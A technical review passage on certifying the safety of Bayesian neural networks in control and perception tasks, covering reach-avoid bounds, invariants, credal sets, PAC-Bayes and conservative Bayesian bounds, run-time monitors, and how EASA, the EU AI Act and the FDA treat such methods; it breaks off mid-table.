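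The last column of the table gives little information by itself, since a cell with a bound of 0.01 counts as much as one with 0.99. A cell with a bound of zero is also not necessarily dangerous. *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021), the first version of this work, reports a bound of zero for the area directly behind an obstacle, although simulated runs passed the obstacle safely.

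Certifying a policy for 50 time steps took about six hours on 90 processor cores, and synthesising one took eight hours. Training the BNN and the first policy took about ten minutes.

### Averages above the formula's ceiling

Some of these averages are higher than the printed formula seems to allow. The noise allowance covers 99% of the noise in each of the four state dimensions, so the formula multiplies the bound by $0.99^4=0.961$ at every step. The bound is therefore at most 0.961 for any cell outside the goal and at most 0.67 for a cell ten steps away.

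For the synthesised policy on V1, the average bound is 0.789 over all cells, and 80.8% of cells have a bound above zero, so the cells with a positive bound must average 0.976. An average that high would require about 40% of these cells to lie in the goal already and all the others to reach it with certainty in a single step, which is implausible for a task with an obstacle in the way. The figures for the learned policy on Zigzag have the same problem.

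One possible explanation is that the program left this factor out. The reported figures would then not account for the chance of unusually large noise, and correcting them would lower the bound by about a third for a cell ten steps from the goal. The comparison between learned and synthesised policies would probably still hold, since the bounds for both would shrink.

### How tight the bounds are

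In 2021, Wicker and colleagues compared certified bounds with success rates in 100 simulated runs, using starting states close to the goal:

| Task and vehicle | Learned policy, simulated | Learned policy, certified | Synthesised policy, simulated | Synthesised policy, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open plane, puck | 0.738 | 0.444 | 0.986 | 0.960 |
| Zigzag, car | 1.00 | 0.786 | 1.00 | 0.855 |
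| Open space, hovercraft | 1.00 | 0.668 | 1.00 | 0.971 |

For the learned policies, the bounds were 0.21 to 0.33 below the simulated rates. For the synthesised ones, two of the three gaps shrank to 0.03. These small gaps may overstate how tight the method is, because the BNNs had Gaussian posteriors and the bounds relied on the 2020 calculation for weight boxes. If the 2021 experiments reused the code in which Batten and colleagues found the error, their certified figures are too high as well. The 2023 experiments with HMC avoid this particular problem because they need no boxes.

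Deeper networks have looser bounds. On half of the V1 state space, with 12 units per layer, the average bound was 0.811 for one hidden layer, 0.763 for two and 0.621 for three. The policies were similar and the networks fitted the data about equally well, so the drop is due more to the difficulty of the proof than to any real danger. When Wicker and colleagues drew more weight samples for the three-layer network, its bound rose to 0.867, and the computation took 1.5 times as long. They do not report the effect of extra samples on the shallower networks.

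### The number of cells

The main obstacle to larger systems is the number of cells. If each of $n$ state dimensions has $m$ divisions, there are $m^n$ cells, and the algorithm has to bound each of them at each of $N$ time steps. The policy for V1 used a grid of 35 × 35 × 5 × 5, or 30,625 cells. With ten divisions per dimension, a system with 12 state dimensions would have a trillion cells. Trying $t$ values for each of $c$ action dimensions multiplies the work by $t^c$.

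Wicker and colleagues tested larger systems, but only for a single step. The largest robot in the 2021 paper is a simulated car with 23 state dimensions, and they certified only that its next action would not move it away from the goal. In 2023, a version of the puck problem with 48 dimensions still had a one-step bound of about 0.5. Such a bound soon becomes useless over a sequence, because ten steps would give $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001. In the 2021 paper, they suggest dividing only the dimensions that matter for safety, which helps if an engineer can identify them.

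### One fixed system

Another limitation is that the model redraws its weights at every step, while a real vehicle, such as the one with misaligned steering, keeps the same dynamics for the whole drive. This mismatch affects both the proof and the prediction.

In the three-cell example, the term $0.70\times0.90$ assumes that the outcomes in Near and Far are independent. If the weights stay the same between steps, the 10% of the posterior that may not get from Near to Goal in one step could lie entirely within the 70% that moves from Far to Near. Only 60% would then be certain to reach Goal through Near. The guaranteed total would be 0.80, so the bound of 0.83 is wrong for a fixed system.

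The gap between the product of the per-step probabilities and the true probability grows with the number of steps. Suppose that at each of 20 steps, weight settings that make up 5% of the posterior fail. Multiplying the per-step success probabilities gives $0.95^{20}\approx 0.36$. But if a different 5% fails each time, with no overlap, every weight setting fails at some step, so a system that keeps the same weights throughout has zero probability of getting through all 20.

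When the posterior is a list of sampled networks, an engineer could repair the bound by running the recursion separately for each network, with its weights fixed for the whole trajectory, and averaging the results. This takes about as many bound propagations as before, because the original algorithm also passes every cell through every sampled network, but it requires storing a table of values for each network. The repair works for checking a given policy. Finding the best policy is harder, because the engineer does not know which network describes the vehicle, and the best action may depend on the observations so far.

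### Safety without a time limit

In *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) place the uncertainty in the controller instead. They assume that the dynamics are known exactly and free of noise, and that a BNN chooses the actions. At each step, the controller draws a network from the posterior and takes the action that network outputs.

They want certain safety rather than a high probability of it. They argue that a 99.9% guarantee for one vehicle is not enough when millions are on the road, and that simulations can never cover unlimited time. But a Gaussian posterior gives some probability to every weight setting, including absurd ones, so a BNN controller will usually have some chance of taking an unsafe action. They therefore look for a box around the average weights within which every network is safe, and the controller rejects any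 weights sampled outside it.

The proof uses an invariant, which is a set of states with three properties:

- It contains every starting state.
- It contains no unsafe state.
- From any state in the set, every network in the box leads to another state in the set.

A system that starts in the set can then never leave it, however long it runs.

For example, suppose a vehicle is $x$ metres from the centre of its lane, and its controller moves it by $-wx$ at each step, so its next position is $(1-w)x$. Let $w$ have mean 1 and standard deviation 0.4. Within two standard deviations, $w$ lies between 0.2 and 1.8, so each step reduces the vehicle's distance from the centre by at least 20%. A vehicle that starts within a metre of the centre therefore stays within a metre forever. With $w=2.1$, it would swing from side to side, moving 10% further out at each step. Values of $w$ that increase the distance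 have a probability of about 1.2%, and the controller has to reject them.

This proof holds for any sequence of weights from the box. Unlike the reach-avoid recursion, it therefore covers both a controller that redraws its weights at every step and one that keeps the same weights throughout.

Real invariants have complicated shapes, so Lechner and colleagues train a second, ordinary neural network to draw the boundary. A solver then searches for a counterexample, such as a state inside the set from which some network in the box leads out. If it finds one, they add it to the training data and train again. If it proves that none exists, the set is a genuine invariant. The solver uses mixed-integer linear programming, which Batten and colleagues consider unable to handle products of unknown weights directly. Lechner and colleagues remove the products. A hidden unit's output $z$ is never negative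 after ReLU, so if a weight lies within $\epsilon$ of its mean $\mu$, then

$$(\mu-\epsilon)\,z\ \le\ wz\ \le\ (\mu+\epsilon)\,z$$

Both limits are linear in $z$ because $\mu$ and $\epsilon$ are known numbers. The paper proves that this description is exact for the whole box, so the solver avoids the looseness that bound propagation adds.

Their controllers had one hidden layer of 16 units, and the tasks had two or three state variables. The table shows the largest boxes that they proved safe, measured in standard deviations on either side of the mean. The last column can be calculated from the number of weights and biases if these are independent Gaussians.

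| Task | Uncertain weights | Largest safe box | Time | Share of the posterior in the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable linear system | Output layer | 2 | 760 s | 45% |
| Unstable linear system | All | 0.5 | 96 s | about $10^{-25}$% |
| Pendulum | Output layer | 2 | 40 s | 45% |
| Pendulum | All | 1.5 | 877 s | 0.009% |
| Collision avoidance | Output layer | 2 | 154 s | 9% |
| Collision avoidance | All | 1.5 | 225 s | 0.000007% |

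Only one of the six searches succeeded without retraining on counterexamples. Starting with random states labelled as safe or unsafe in simulations also helped. Without these states, the search failed on both collision-avoidance controllers.

The last column shows that the safe controller can be very different from the original BNN. Rejecting whole networks is impractical when nearly every draw falls outside the box, but the computer can draw each weight separately within its limits. With limits of half a standard deviation, this reduces the spread of the weights to 28% of its original size, so the controller loses most of the uncertainty that the posterior expressed.

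The algorithm as published also returns "Unsafe" when it runs out of time, although it has only failed to find a proof of safety. Lechner and colleagues leave to future work a method for proving that a set of weights is unsafe, as well as systems with random dynamics. For a vehicle, the hardest assumption to meet is that the dynamics are known exactly, because this excludes the uncertainty that Wicker and colleagues set out to bound.

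### Fixed systems and larger state spaces since 2024

Some newer methods keep the unknown system fixed, though they do not use BNNs. *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments* (2024) considers environments that are drawn from an unknown distribution and then keep the same parameters. The method trains a policy on one sample of environments and tests it on another. It uses trajectories to estimate a range for each environment's transition probabilities, then computes the policy's worst performance within that range. This gives a guarantee that, with a chosen confidence, the policy performs at or above a stated level in all but a stated share of new environments. In principle, networks drawn from a posterior could serve as the environments.

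*Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) assumes a single unknown function, which the controller learns while it controls the system. The model gives a mean and a variance for each prediction, as a Gaussian process does. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true function stays within the model's error bounds everywhere. The safety proof rests on this single event, which covers every step, so the chance of failure does not build up over the trajectory.

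In *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026) use conformal prediction instead of a posterior to put an interval around the predicted dynamics at each time step. They then check whether every trajectory within these intervals is safe. They also train policies to increase the number of steps for which the guarantee holds.

Other researchers avoid the grid of cells by searching for a certificate function, which assigns a number to every state. Suppose this function is never negative, is at most 1 at the start, and is at least 20 in every unsafe state. Suppose also that it falls on average by at least some fixed amount at each step until the system reaches the goal. The chance of entering an unsafe state before reaching the goal is then at most 1/20, so the reach-avoid probability is at least 0.95. *Data-Driven Certificate Synthesis*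 (2025) presents such functions as an alternative to dividing up the state space, which is hard in higher dimensions. According to *VeRecycle* (2025), the best current methods represent the function as a neural network and correct it with counterexamples, much as Lechner and colleagues do with their invariant. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) learns the controller and the certificate function together for continuous-time systems.

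Using a certificate function still requires a proof that its conditions hold in every state. If the dynamics come from a BNN, the average in the third condition is also taken over the posterior, and a function that falls on average when the weights are redrawn may rise steadily under one fixed setting of the weights.

*PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (2026) uses a finite sample of disturbances to bound the probability that a system reaches a target set safely (a reach-avoid guarantee). The target set is invariant, meaning the system cannot leave it after entering, so the bound holds for unlimited time. Because the method relies on sampling, there is a small added chance that the guarantee is wrong.

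*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) computes the reachable states of systems with neural dynamics and neural controllers in parallel. Its bounds are differentiable, so a training procedure can adjust the networks to tighten them. A guarantee for one fixed but unknown system requires checking each sampled network separately, and a tool like this could speed up those checks.

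## What a certificate over weights adds and what it assumes

Proving a property for a whole posterior is harder than proving it for one network. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe several methods for fixed weights that are complete, meaning that they always determine whether a property holds, given enough time. Wicker and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no method for BNNs was both sound and complete. Including uncertain weights in the proof leads to looser bounds and more computation, so an engineer needs a good reason to do it.

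### All inputs or all plausible networks

Suppose the engineer in the braking example takes the most probable network, A, and proves that its obstacle probability stays between 0.01 and 0.04 for every image in $T$. Both bounds are below 1/21, so a vehicle that uses only A provably continues. The proof is correct, but it covers only one of the functions that fit the data, and networks B and C have the other half of the posterior probability. If C gives an obstacle probability of at least 0.24 throughout $T$, it contributes at least 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.048 to the average, which is above the threshold whatever A and B output. A certificate for the averaged decision would then prove that the vehicle should stop for every image in $T$.

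The certificate for A would be enough if nearly all the other networks behaved like A. Let a share $\pi$ of the posterior stay below 0.04 throughout $T$, and let the rest output anything up to 1. The averaged obstacle probability is then at most

$$0.04\,\pi+(1-\pi)$$

This is below 1/21 only if $\pi$ is above 0.992. The engineer needs a proof over the weights to know that more than 99.2% of the posterior meets this limit.

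Averaging over the weights does not by itself protect against altered images. The vehicle stops on the original image, but an attacker who alters the image can make it continue by lowering C's output enough, and uncertainty scores often fail to reveal such attacks. The decision depends on both the image and the average over networks, so a guarantee for it has to cover both, as decision robustness does.

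### How overconfidence can improve a certificate

The most serious objection to this argument is that the bound holds only for the posterior used in the proof, as Wicker and colleagues acknowledge, and that posterior may be wrong.

The one-weight network from the section on certified bounds shows the problem. With a standard deviation of 0.1 for the weight, its probabilistic robustness is 0.965. If an approximation halves the standard deviation, the figure rises to 0.9999. If the correct standard deviation is 0.2, the true figure is 0.818. In the extreme case, the approximate posterior shrinks to a single point, and the certificate over weights covers only one network.

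Wicker and colleagues compared VI with HMC on the navigation task with one obstacle:

| Policy and posterior | Success in simulation | Average lower bound | Cells with a bound above zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, VI | 83.2% | 0.399 | 69.6% |
| Learned, HMC | 78.9% | 0.212 | 63.9% |
| Synthesised, VI | 100% | 0.762 | 85.1% |
| Synthesised, HMC | 94% | 0.789 | 80.8% |

VI showed five to ten times less epistemic uncertainty than HMC, and its average bound for the learned policies was almost twice as high. Wicker and colleagues attribute the difference to VI's known tendency to underestimate uncertainty, which raises the bound without making the puck safer.

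The comparison does not isolate this effect because the learned policies differed as well as the posteriors. The VI policy did slightly better in simulation, so part of its advantage may be real. If the VI bounds relied on the 2020 calculation for weight boxes, the error that Batten and colleagues found may also have raised those bounds.

The gap closed after policy synthesis, and the HMC bound ended up slightly higher. This suggests that a policy chosen for safety can compensate for a wider posterior, at least on this layout. But the two bounds are still not equally strong evidence, because the VI bound covers a much narrower range of possible dynamics.

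A higher bound can also come from a better model. When Wicker and colleagues trained the VI network for only 10 epochs, its predictions over ten steps had large errors. After 250 epochs, the predictions were close to the true trajectories and the certificates had improved too. An engineer has to compare the predictions with real trajectories to tell whether a bound is high because the model is accurate or because it is overconfident.

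An error in the posterior can change probabilistic robustness and averaged class probabilities by at most $d$, the total variation distance between the approximate and the correct posterior. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two posteriors give to any set of weights. In an earlier example, the certified lower bound on the averaged obstacle probability was 0.066, only 0.018 above the threshold, so a distance of 0.02 could invalidate the decision to stop. On CIFAR-10, Izmailov and colleagues found an average distance of 0.136 between the *predictions* of VI and HMC, and the distance between two weight distributions is at least as large as the distance between their predictions. That was a different network and task, but it suggests that small margins offer little protection.

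### The prior, the noise and the inputs

Even computing the posterior exactly cannot correct a wrong model. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues point out in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) that if the true theory is not among the candidates, the posterior concentrates on the candidates closest to it as independent data accumulate. A BNN's posterior can therefore keep narrowing around a wrong function, which makes certificates easier to obtain.

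The noise model matters most over a sequence of steps. The navigation model assumes Gaussian noise of constant size. If the real noise were 1.5 times as large as assumed, the highest success probability that the printed formula could guarantee over ten steps would fall from 67% to 3%.

A certificate also depends on the choice of $T$. Kwiatkowska and Zhang consider limits on pixel changes a reasonable stand-in for minor visual changes, but they want future methods to cover moving objects and changes in lighting. They also describe language models that were trained with interval bounds to withstand word substitutions but still lacked robustness to changes in syntax and meaning.

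Zhang and colleagues show that the type of change to an input can matter a great deal. They altered images of handwritten digits in three ways and scored a BNN from −1 (safe) to 1 (confidently wrong). The upper tail of the scores lay around zero for random noise, between about 0.1 and 0.3 for contrast changes, and between about 0.25 and 0.75 for rotation, so testing only noise would have missed the most confident errors.

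Finally, the certificate assumes that the world stays as it was in the training data. If a vehicle's tyres wear down, a bound computed for new tyres no longer describes its movements. The bound also does not cover a type of road user that was missing from the training data.

### Sets of posteriors

When a prior is doubtful, one can use several. Caprio, Dutta and colleagues (2023) do this in *Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* with credal sets, which contain a few chosen distributions and all their mixtures. The user picks $K$ priors, for instance centred on negative, zero and positive weights, and $S$ likelihoods, which can represent different network architectures. VI then fits a posterior for each of the $K\times S$ combinations. Caprio and colleagues think two to five priors and likelihoods are usually enough.

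The method reports the lowest and highest probability of an event among the resulting predictions, instead of combining them into one average. Suppose three priors lead to averaged obstacle probabilities of 0.03, 0.04 and 0.10. A vehicle using a BNN with either of the first two priors would continue. A cautious engineer would let it continue only if the highest of the three probabilities were below 1/21, so here it stops. The method can also report a set of outputs that has at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, under every distribution in the credal set.

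These statements apply to the real world only if the credal set contains the true distribution. Caprio and colleagues prove that the set is never further from the true distribution than any of its members is, but this follows directly from the definition of distance to a set, as they acknowledge in a footnote. The result does not show that the true distribution is in the set or even close to it.

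They also write that the right posterior must be in the set if the right prior and likelihood are in their sets. This is true for mixtures of priors but can fail for mixtures of likelihoods. Suppose there are three functions, all equally probable beforehand, and two training examples. Under one likelihood, the functions give each observed label a probability of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.6. Under the other, the probabilities are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.6. If the same likelihood applies to both examples, the third function has a posterior probability of 0.31, whichever likelihood it is. If the first likelihood applies to one example and the second to the other, its posterior probability is 0.67, which no mixture of the two posteriors can reach.

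Caprio and colleagues warn that variational inference may also collapse the set by mapping several different posteriors to the same Gaussian, which would understate the uncertainty. They consider this highly unlikely in practice and suggest switching to another approximation if it happens.

Their image experiments used four BNNs with the same architecture and different random seeds, which they treated as four priors. This makes the experiments a weak test of whether the method protects against a wrong prior. When they rejected uncertain images, their method had higher average accuracy than the alternatives on corrupted digits and clothing, and comparable accuracy on the other two datasets.

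Credal sets alone do not cover worst-case inputs, but an engineer can add this coverage by computing a certificate for each of the $K\times S$ posteriors and using the worst bound. That bound holds for every mixture of the posteriors, because a mixture's averaged prediction is the same mixture of their averaged predictions. This takes $K\times S$ times as much computation as certifying one posterior.

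### PAC-Bayes bounds

PAC-Bayes bounds do not need a correct prior at all. Let $R(w)$ be the error rate of the network with weights $w$ on new inputs, and $\hat R(w)$ its error rate on $n$ training examples. If the examples are independent draws from the same source as the new inputs, a standard version of the bound is

$$\mathbb{E}_q[R(w)]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_q[\hat R(w)]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)+\ln(2\sqrt n/\delta)}{2n}}$$

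With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of training set, the bound holds for every distribution $q$ over the weights at once. $q$ need not be close to the true posterior. The user must fix the prior $p$ before seeing the data, but $p$ can be a poor guess, which makes the bound looser but not false.

Unlike a robustness certificate, this bound penalises overconfidence. With 10,000 examples, a KL divergence of 500 and 95% confidence, the square root adds 0.159 to the training error. Halving the standard deviations of 1,000 Gaussian weights can increase the KL divergence by as much as 693, which would raise the penalty to 0.245.

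The bound can cover worst-case inputs if an example counts as an error whenever a verifier cannot prove the network safe for all permitted changes to it. The bound then limits how often the verifier will fail to prove a sampled network safe on new examples. But this is an average over inputs, like the coverage of conformal prediction, so it does not guarantee a safe decision for any particular scene. The penalty of 0.159 is also large compared with the braking threshold of 1/21 (about 0.048). Reducing it to 0.016 would take a million examples, if the KL divergence stayed at 500.

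### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference comes from safety assurance and treats the vehicle as a single system with an unknown failure rate. The assessor needs to specify only part of a prior, such as a 90% probability that the system fails on at most one trip in 100,000. The calculation uses the least favourable prior that fits this belief.

Let $\theta$ be the assessor's initial confidence that the failure rate is at most $\epsilon$, and let the required rate be $p$, which is higher than $\epsilon$. After $n$ trips without a failure, the least favourable prior puts the good cases at exactly $\epsilon$ and the bad ones just above $p$. The probability that the system meets the requirement is then at least

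$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

If the requirement is at most one failure in 10,000 trips, the initial 90% confidence rises to 95.7% after 10,000 trips without a failure and to 99.9% after 50,000.

This approach addresses the complaint that the prior is arbitrary, because the assessor has to defend only one belief. It also avoids the approximate posterior over weights. But it assumes that trips are independent and that conditions do not change, and it does not identify which images cause failures. It could complement a certificate for the network, and that certificate might be part of the evidence for the initial 90%.

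### The most harmful plausible theory

Bengio and colleagues propose a check that runs before each action an AI system takes. They compare rival theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. A majority vote can overrule that member, so the system uses the highest probability of harm that any member gives, which can't be lower than the true one. The method considers only theories that are plausible enough given the data, to keep far-fetched ones from blocking actions.

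It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each one that holds at least a share $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all theories ranked above it. In the braking example, these shares are 1 for A, 0.375 for B and 0.2 for C:

| $\alpha$ | Networks kept | Highest obstacle probability | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | A | 0.02 | Continue |
| 0.3 | A, B | 0.05 | Stop |
| 0.1 | A, B, C | 0.60 | Stop |

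The theorem requires $\alpha$ to be below $\delta$ times the prior probability of the true theory. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the highest probability of harm among the theories kept is at least the true probability of harm at every time step and for every input, even if the data are not independent. A simpler bound multiplies each theory's posterior probability by its probability of harm, takes the largest result and divides it by $\delta$ times the true theory's prior. For these three networks, with equal priors and $\delta=0.05$, that gives 7.2, which is useless as a limit because a probability cannot exceed 1.

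The stronger bound can be very conservative. With the same priors and $\delta$, $\alpha$ must be below 0.0167. After three clear roads, C still has a posterior probability of 0.0173 and stays in the set, so the vehicle stops, even though the Bayes decision is to continue. A fourth clear road removes C, but B's obstacle probability of 0.05 is still above the threshold. With $\alpha$ just below its limit, removing B would take about 115 clear roads in a row.

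Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated game with ten actions, in which a reward above a certain level caused an explosion. The agent had to learn which of 1,024 possible rules determined the rewards. With a small $\alpha$, the check rejected almost every action, so the agent caused few explosions but earned little reward. With a large $\alpha$, the check usually underestimated the danger of actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion. At intermediate values, it performed much like a check based on the ordinary posterior average.

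The experiment therefore shows no clear advantage for the cautious bound over averaging, even though the true rule was among the candidates. The setup also favoured averaging, because the agent started with a uniform prior and the true rule was drawn uniformly at random. The cautious bound should help more if the prior badly underrates the true theory, but the permitted $\alpha$ is then smaller and the check is stricter.

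The theorem does not apply directly to a BNN, because it requires a countable list of theories and a positive prior probability for the true one. A Gaussian prior gives every weight setting a probability of zero. Bengio and colleagues also list the effect of approximation errors as an open problem, including the possibility that an agent learns to exploit loopholes in the estimate of harm, so worst-case inputs matter here too if a neural network computes that estimate.

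### One verified network and a monitor

An engineer might instead verify a single network and add a run-time monitor, a separate system that triggers a safe response, such as braking, in situations where the network may be wrong. A single network is much easier to verify. For one traffic-sign classifier, for example, Kwiatkowska and Zhang report a certificate for all changes to a "keep right" sign up to an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.463, while the best upper limit on the safe distance was about 3.

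This can be enough if the monitor has its own source of information. Suppose the vehicle has a radar that detects 90% of obstacles, gives no false alarms, and misses obstacles independently of the camera. If the averaged obstacle probability from the camera is 0.145 and the radar detects nothing, the probability falls to 0.017 and the vehicle can continue. Even a detection rate of 71% would be enough.

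If network C is right, however, the obstacle probability from the camera is 0.60, and the radar would have to detect about 97% of obstacles. The engineer therefore still must estimate how wrong the verified network could be and measure the radar's detection rate in the scenes where the camera fails.

A monitor that uses the same camera image as the network is harder to justify, because one alteration could mislead both. A score based on disagreement between sampled networks would need its own bound over weights and inputs. Wicker and colleagues write that existing monitors for sequences of actions either could not handle continuous states and actions or needed a known model of the system's physics. An engineer with such a model would have less need for a BNN to learn the dynamics.

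## What regulators and safety standards require

An engineer who has certified a BNN still needs an authority's permission to use it in an aircraft, a car or a hospital. The main laws and standards neither require nor rule out BNNs, but some of their conditions are harder to meet with a distribution over weights than with a single network.

### Aviation rules in draft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) describes what it expects from machine learning in a concept paper. Issue 02, from March 2024, covers systems that assist people and systems that make decisions a person can override. The paper is not law, but applicants can use it to prepare for an approval until formal rules exist. In its 2023 roadmap, EASA wrote that it was already applying its earlier concept papers to real projects through special conditions, which are requirements for one product.

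The formal rules are still proposals. In November 2025 EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, known as NPA 2025-07, in response to the EU's AI Act. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* describes them as the first step of a longer rulemaking task. In June 2026 EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and operations with no person present, and invited comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). Both documents were still proposals in September, when EASA presented its approach to Asian and Pacific authorities (EASA, 2026).

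The joint engineering standard for machine learning in aircraft is numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In August 2025, the two bodies writing it, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), were aiming to publish it in June 2026. In an undated listing, EUROCAE describes it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

The FAA, the American aviation authority, published a *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. It contains principles and plans, not tests that an applicant must pass, so it does not require uncertainty estimates or formal proofs. One principle is to distinguish AI that stops learning before it goes into use from AI that keeps learning. A BNN with a fixed posterior would presumably belong to the first group, even if it draws new weights for every prediction.

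### How EASA treats uncertainty

EASA takes its definitions of epistemic and aleatory uncertainty from Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen. Applicants should list every source of uncertainty that affects the network and classify each as epistemic or aleatory. They should reduce aleatory uncertainty as far as is practical, assess its effects on the whole system, and allow for it cautiously in any calculation of failure rates.

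For epistemic uncertainty, the agency relies on what it calls learning assurance, a set of controls on how developers collect data, train the network and verify it. It does not ask for a measure of epistemic uncertainty with each prediction, which is what a BNN provides. Uncertainty estimates are therefore optional, though the agency notes that some applications may be able to produce them for their outputs, and that they may feed monitors and contribute to the safety case. Neither the section on safety assessment nor the objective on robustness mentions Bayesian methods. The questions for applicants that EASA listed in September 2026 cover robustness, changes in the data and unexpected behaviour after deployment, but not uncertainty estimates.

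This approach partly avoids Young's objection that more data of the usual kind may not reduce epistemic uncertainty. Applicants first define the operational design domain, the conditions in which the network has to work, and then show that the data cover it. If the domain includes snow, they need winter recordings before approval, whether or not the sampled networks disagree about snow. If it excludes snow, the system needs a way to detect snow and respond safely.

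EASA expects monitoring for inputs outside the domain. A simple check of limits can be enough for a few sensor readings, but for images EASA suggests a separate detector of unfamiliar inputs. An applicant could propose using the disagreement between sampled networks as that detector, but would have to show how often it misses an unfamiliar input, which an average calibration score does not measure.

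### Formal methods and frozen weights

EASA asks applicants to verify that the trained network is stable throughout its operational design domain and robust in adverse conditions, and says the tests should include unfamiliar inputs and adversarial cases. It calls formal methods a promising way to show robustness but notes that they seem limited to local evaluations. For example, a certificate for small changes to one image does not cover the whole domain, as the applicant must. The agency also suggests using formal methods to find adversarial inputs to add to the training data.

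Formal methods have a clearer role later in development. Before a network goes into an aircraft, engineers convert it to run on the aircraft's hardware, often with less precise arithmetic. They then have to show that the conversion preserved the network's properties, which EASA expects to require specific methods, such as formal ones.

A small conversion error can invalidate a certificate that has a narrow margin. Suppose an engineer has proved that the averaged obstacle probability is at least 0.050, just above the braking threshold of 1/21, or 0.0476. If the vehicle's chip stores probabilities in steps of 1/256 and rounds down, 0.050 becomes 0.0469 and the vehicle does not brake.

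The conversion guidance also assumes that the weights become constant once training ends. A BNN that draws weights from a Gaussian while it runs does not meet this assumption. An engineer could instead sample a set of networks in advance and store them. Every weight is then constant, the same input always gives the same output, and a certificate can cover exactly the networks on board.

But running every network in a stored list takes a lot of computation. If a processor needs 5 milliseconds per network and runs 720 networks one after another, each prediction takes 3.6 seconds. A car at 108 km/h travels 108 metres in that time. Graphics processors could run many of the networks in parallel, but EASA writes that its existing hardware guidance does not account for their particular features and that they will need separate guidance.

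The agency also asks for generalisation bounds, which limit how much worse a network may do on new inputs than in training. PAC-Bayes bounds do this and apply naturally to a distribution over weights, but they require a lot of data. If the sampled networks make no errors in training and the KL divergence from the prior is 500, even a sharper version of the earlier PAC-Bayes bound requires about 51 million independent examples to show, with 95% confidence, that the average error rate is below one in 100,000. EASA cautions applicants to take into account that such errors are averages.

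### The AI Act, road vehicles and medical devices

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. They must also take measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. The article does not require uncertainty estimates or formal proofs, and it does not mention Bayesian methods. The Commission's 2021 proposal listed "Bayesian estimation" among the techniques that counted as AI, but the final law dropped the list.

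The European Commission (2025) proposed amendments to the Act. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026) reports that the changes took effect on 27 July 2026. They moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Aircraft and cars come under Article 15 only indirectly, through their own safety laws, which is why EASA is writing separate specifications.

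For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) gives guidance on AI in safety-related functions. This publicly available specification, a step below a full international standard, calls for an assurance argument supported by evidence about the data, the tests and the measures developers take during operation. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, lists what a safety case must address and requires an independent assessment, but lets the developer choose the technology and evidence. Under either document, a developer could offer uncertainty estimates or a formal proof as evidence, but neither requires a BNN.

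The American medical regulator, the FDA, issued draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. It recommends confidence intervals around performance results, separate results for subgroups of patients, and plans for monitoring after release. These confidence intervals show how precisely a study measured average performance, not how uncertain the network is about one patient's scan. The FDA's 2010 guidance on Bayesian statistics covers combining the results of a clinical trial with earlier evidence, so it is no precedent for distributions over a network's weights.

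### The place of a certificate in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a given use in given conditions. A certificate can support one step in this argument. For the braking vehicle, that step might be the claim that the software commands a stop for every image in $T$. The proof does not show that $T$ covers the scenes the vehicle will meet, so the safety case needs other evidence of that.

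| Claim | Evidence needed | Closest request in EASA's concept paper |
|---|---|---|
| The images in $T$ represent the hazard | Recordings of obstacles in rain, glare and darkness | Data covering the whole operational design domain |
| The posterior is adequate for its purpose | Repeated fits, comparison with better samplers, calibration tests for each condition | Analysis of the learning algorithm's stability |
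| The software commands a stop for every image in $T$ | The certificate | Verification of robustness |
| The vehicle's computer runs the same function in time | Tests and proofs on the actual hardware | Checks on conversion, hardware and running time |
| Conditions stay as assumed | Records from operation, with limits that trigger a response | Continuous safety assessment |

The evidence needed for the second claim depends on what the BNN does. If the vehicle uses the same posterior as the proof, the certificate correctly describes the vehicle's behaviour on $T$, even if that posterior is a poor approximation. The engineer has decided separately that the images in $T$ contain an obstacle. The accuracy of the posterior matters more for scenes outside $T$, where the vehicle relies on a calibrated obstacle probability. It matters most when the BNN predicts the vehicle's motion, as in the reach-avoid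 proofs, because an error in the posterior is then an error about how the vehicle really moves.

EASA has no objective for checking a posterior. The nearest one is to assess how the result of training changes with the random starting weights, the optimisation method and small changes to the data. Running several HMC chains or VI fits would provide some of this evidence, although all the runs could still miss the same part of the posterior. Under the usual division of work, the applicant would do these checks, a sufficiently independent quality team would confirm that the checks followed the agreed process, and the authority would review the evidence. Its reviewers would need enough statistical knowledge to notice that network C was missing.

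### One in a billion and 0.98

EASA's guidance for large aeroplanes, AMC 25.1309, sets acceptable failure rates according to the harm a failure can cause. The figures below are averages per flight hour. The last column shows the current limit in the concept paper, where EASA excludes neural networks from the two highest assurance levels until it has more experience.

| Worst effect of the failure | Highest acceptable rate | Usual assurance level | Neural networks accepted for now |
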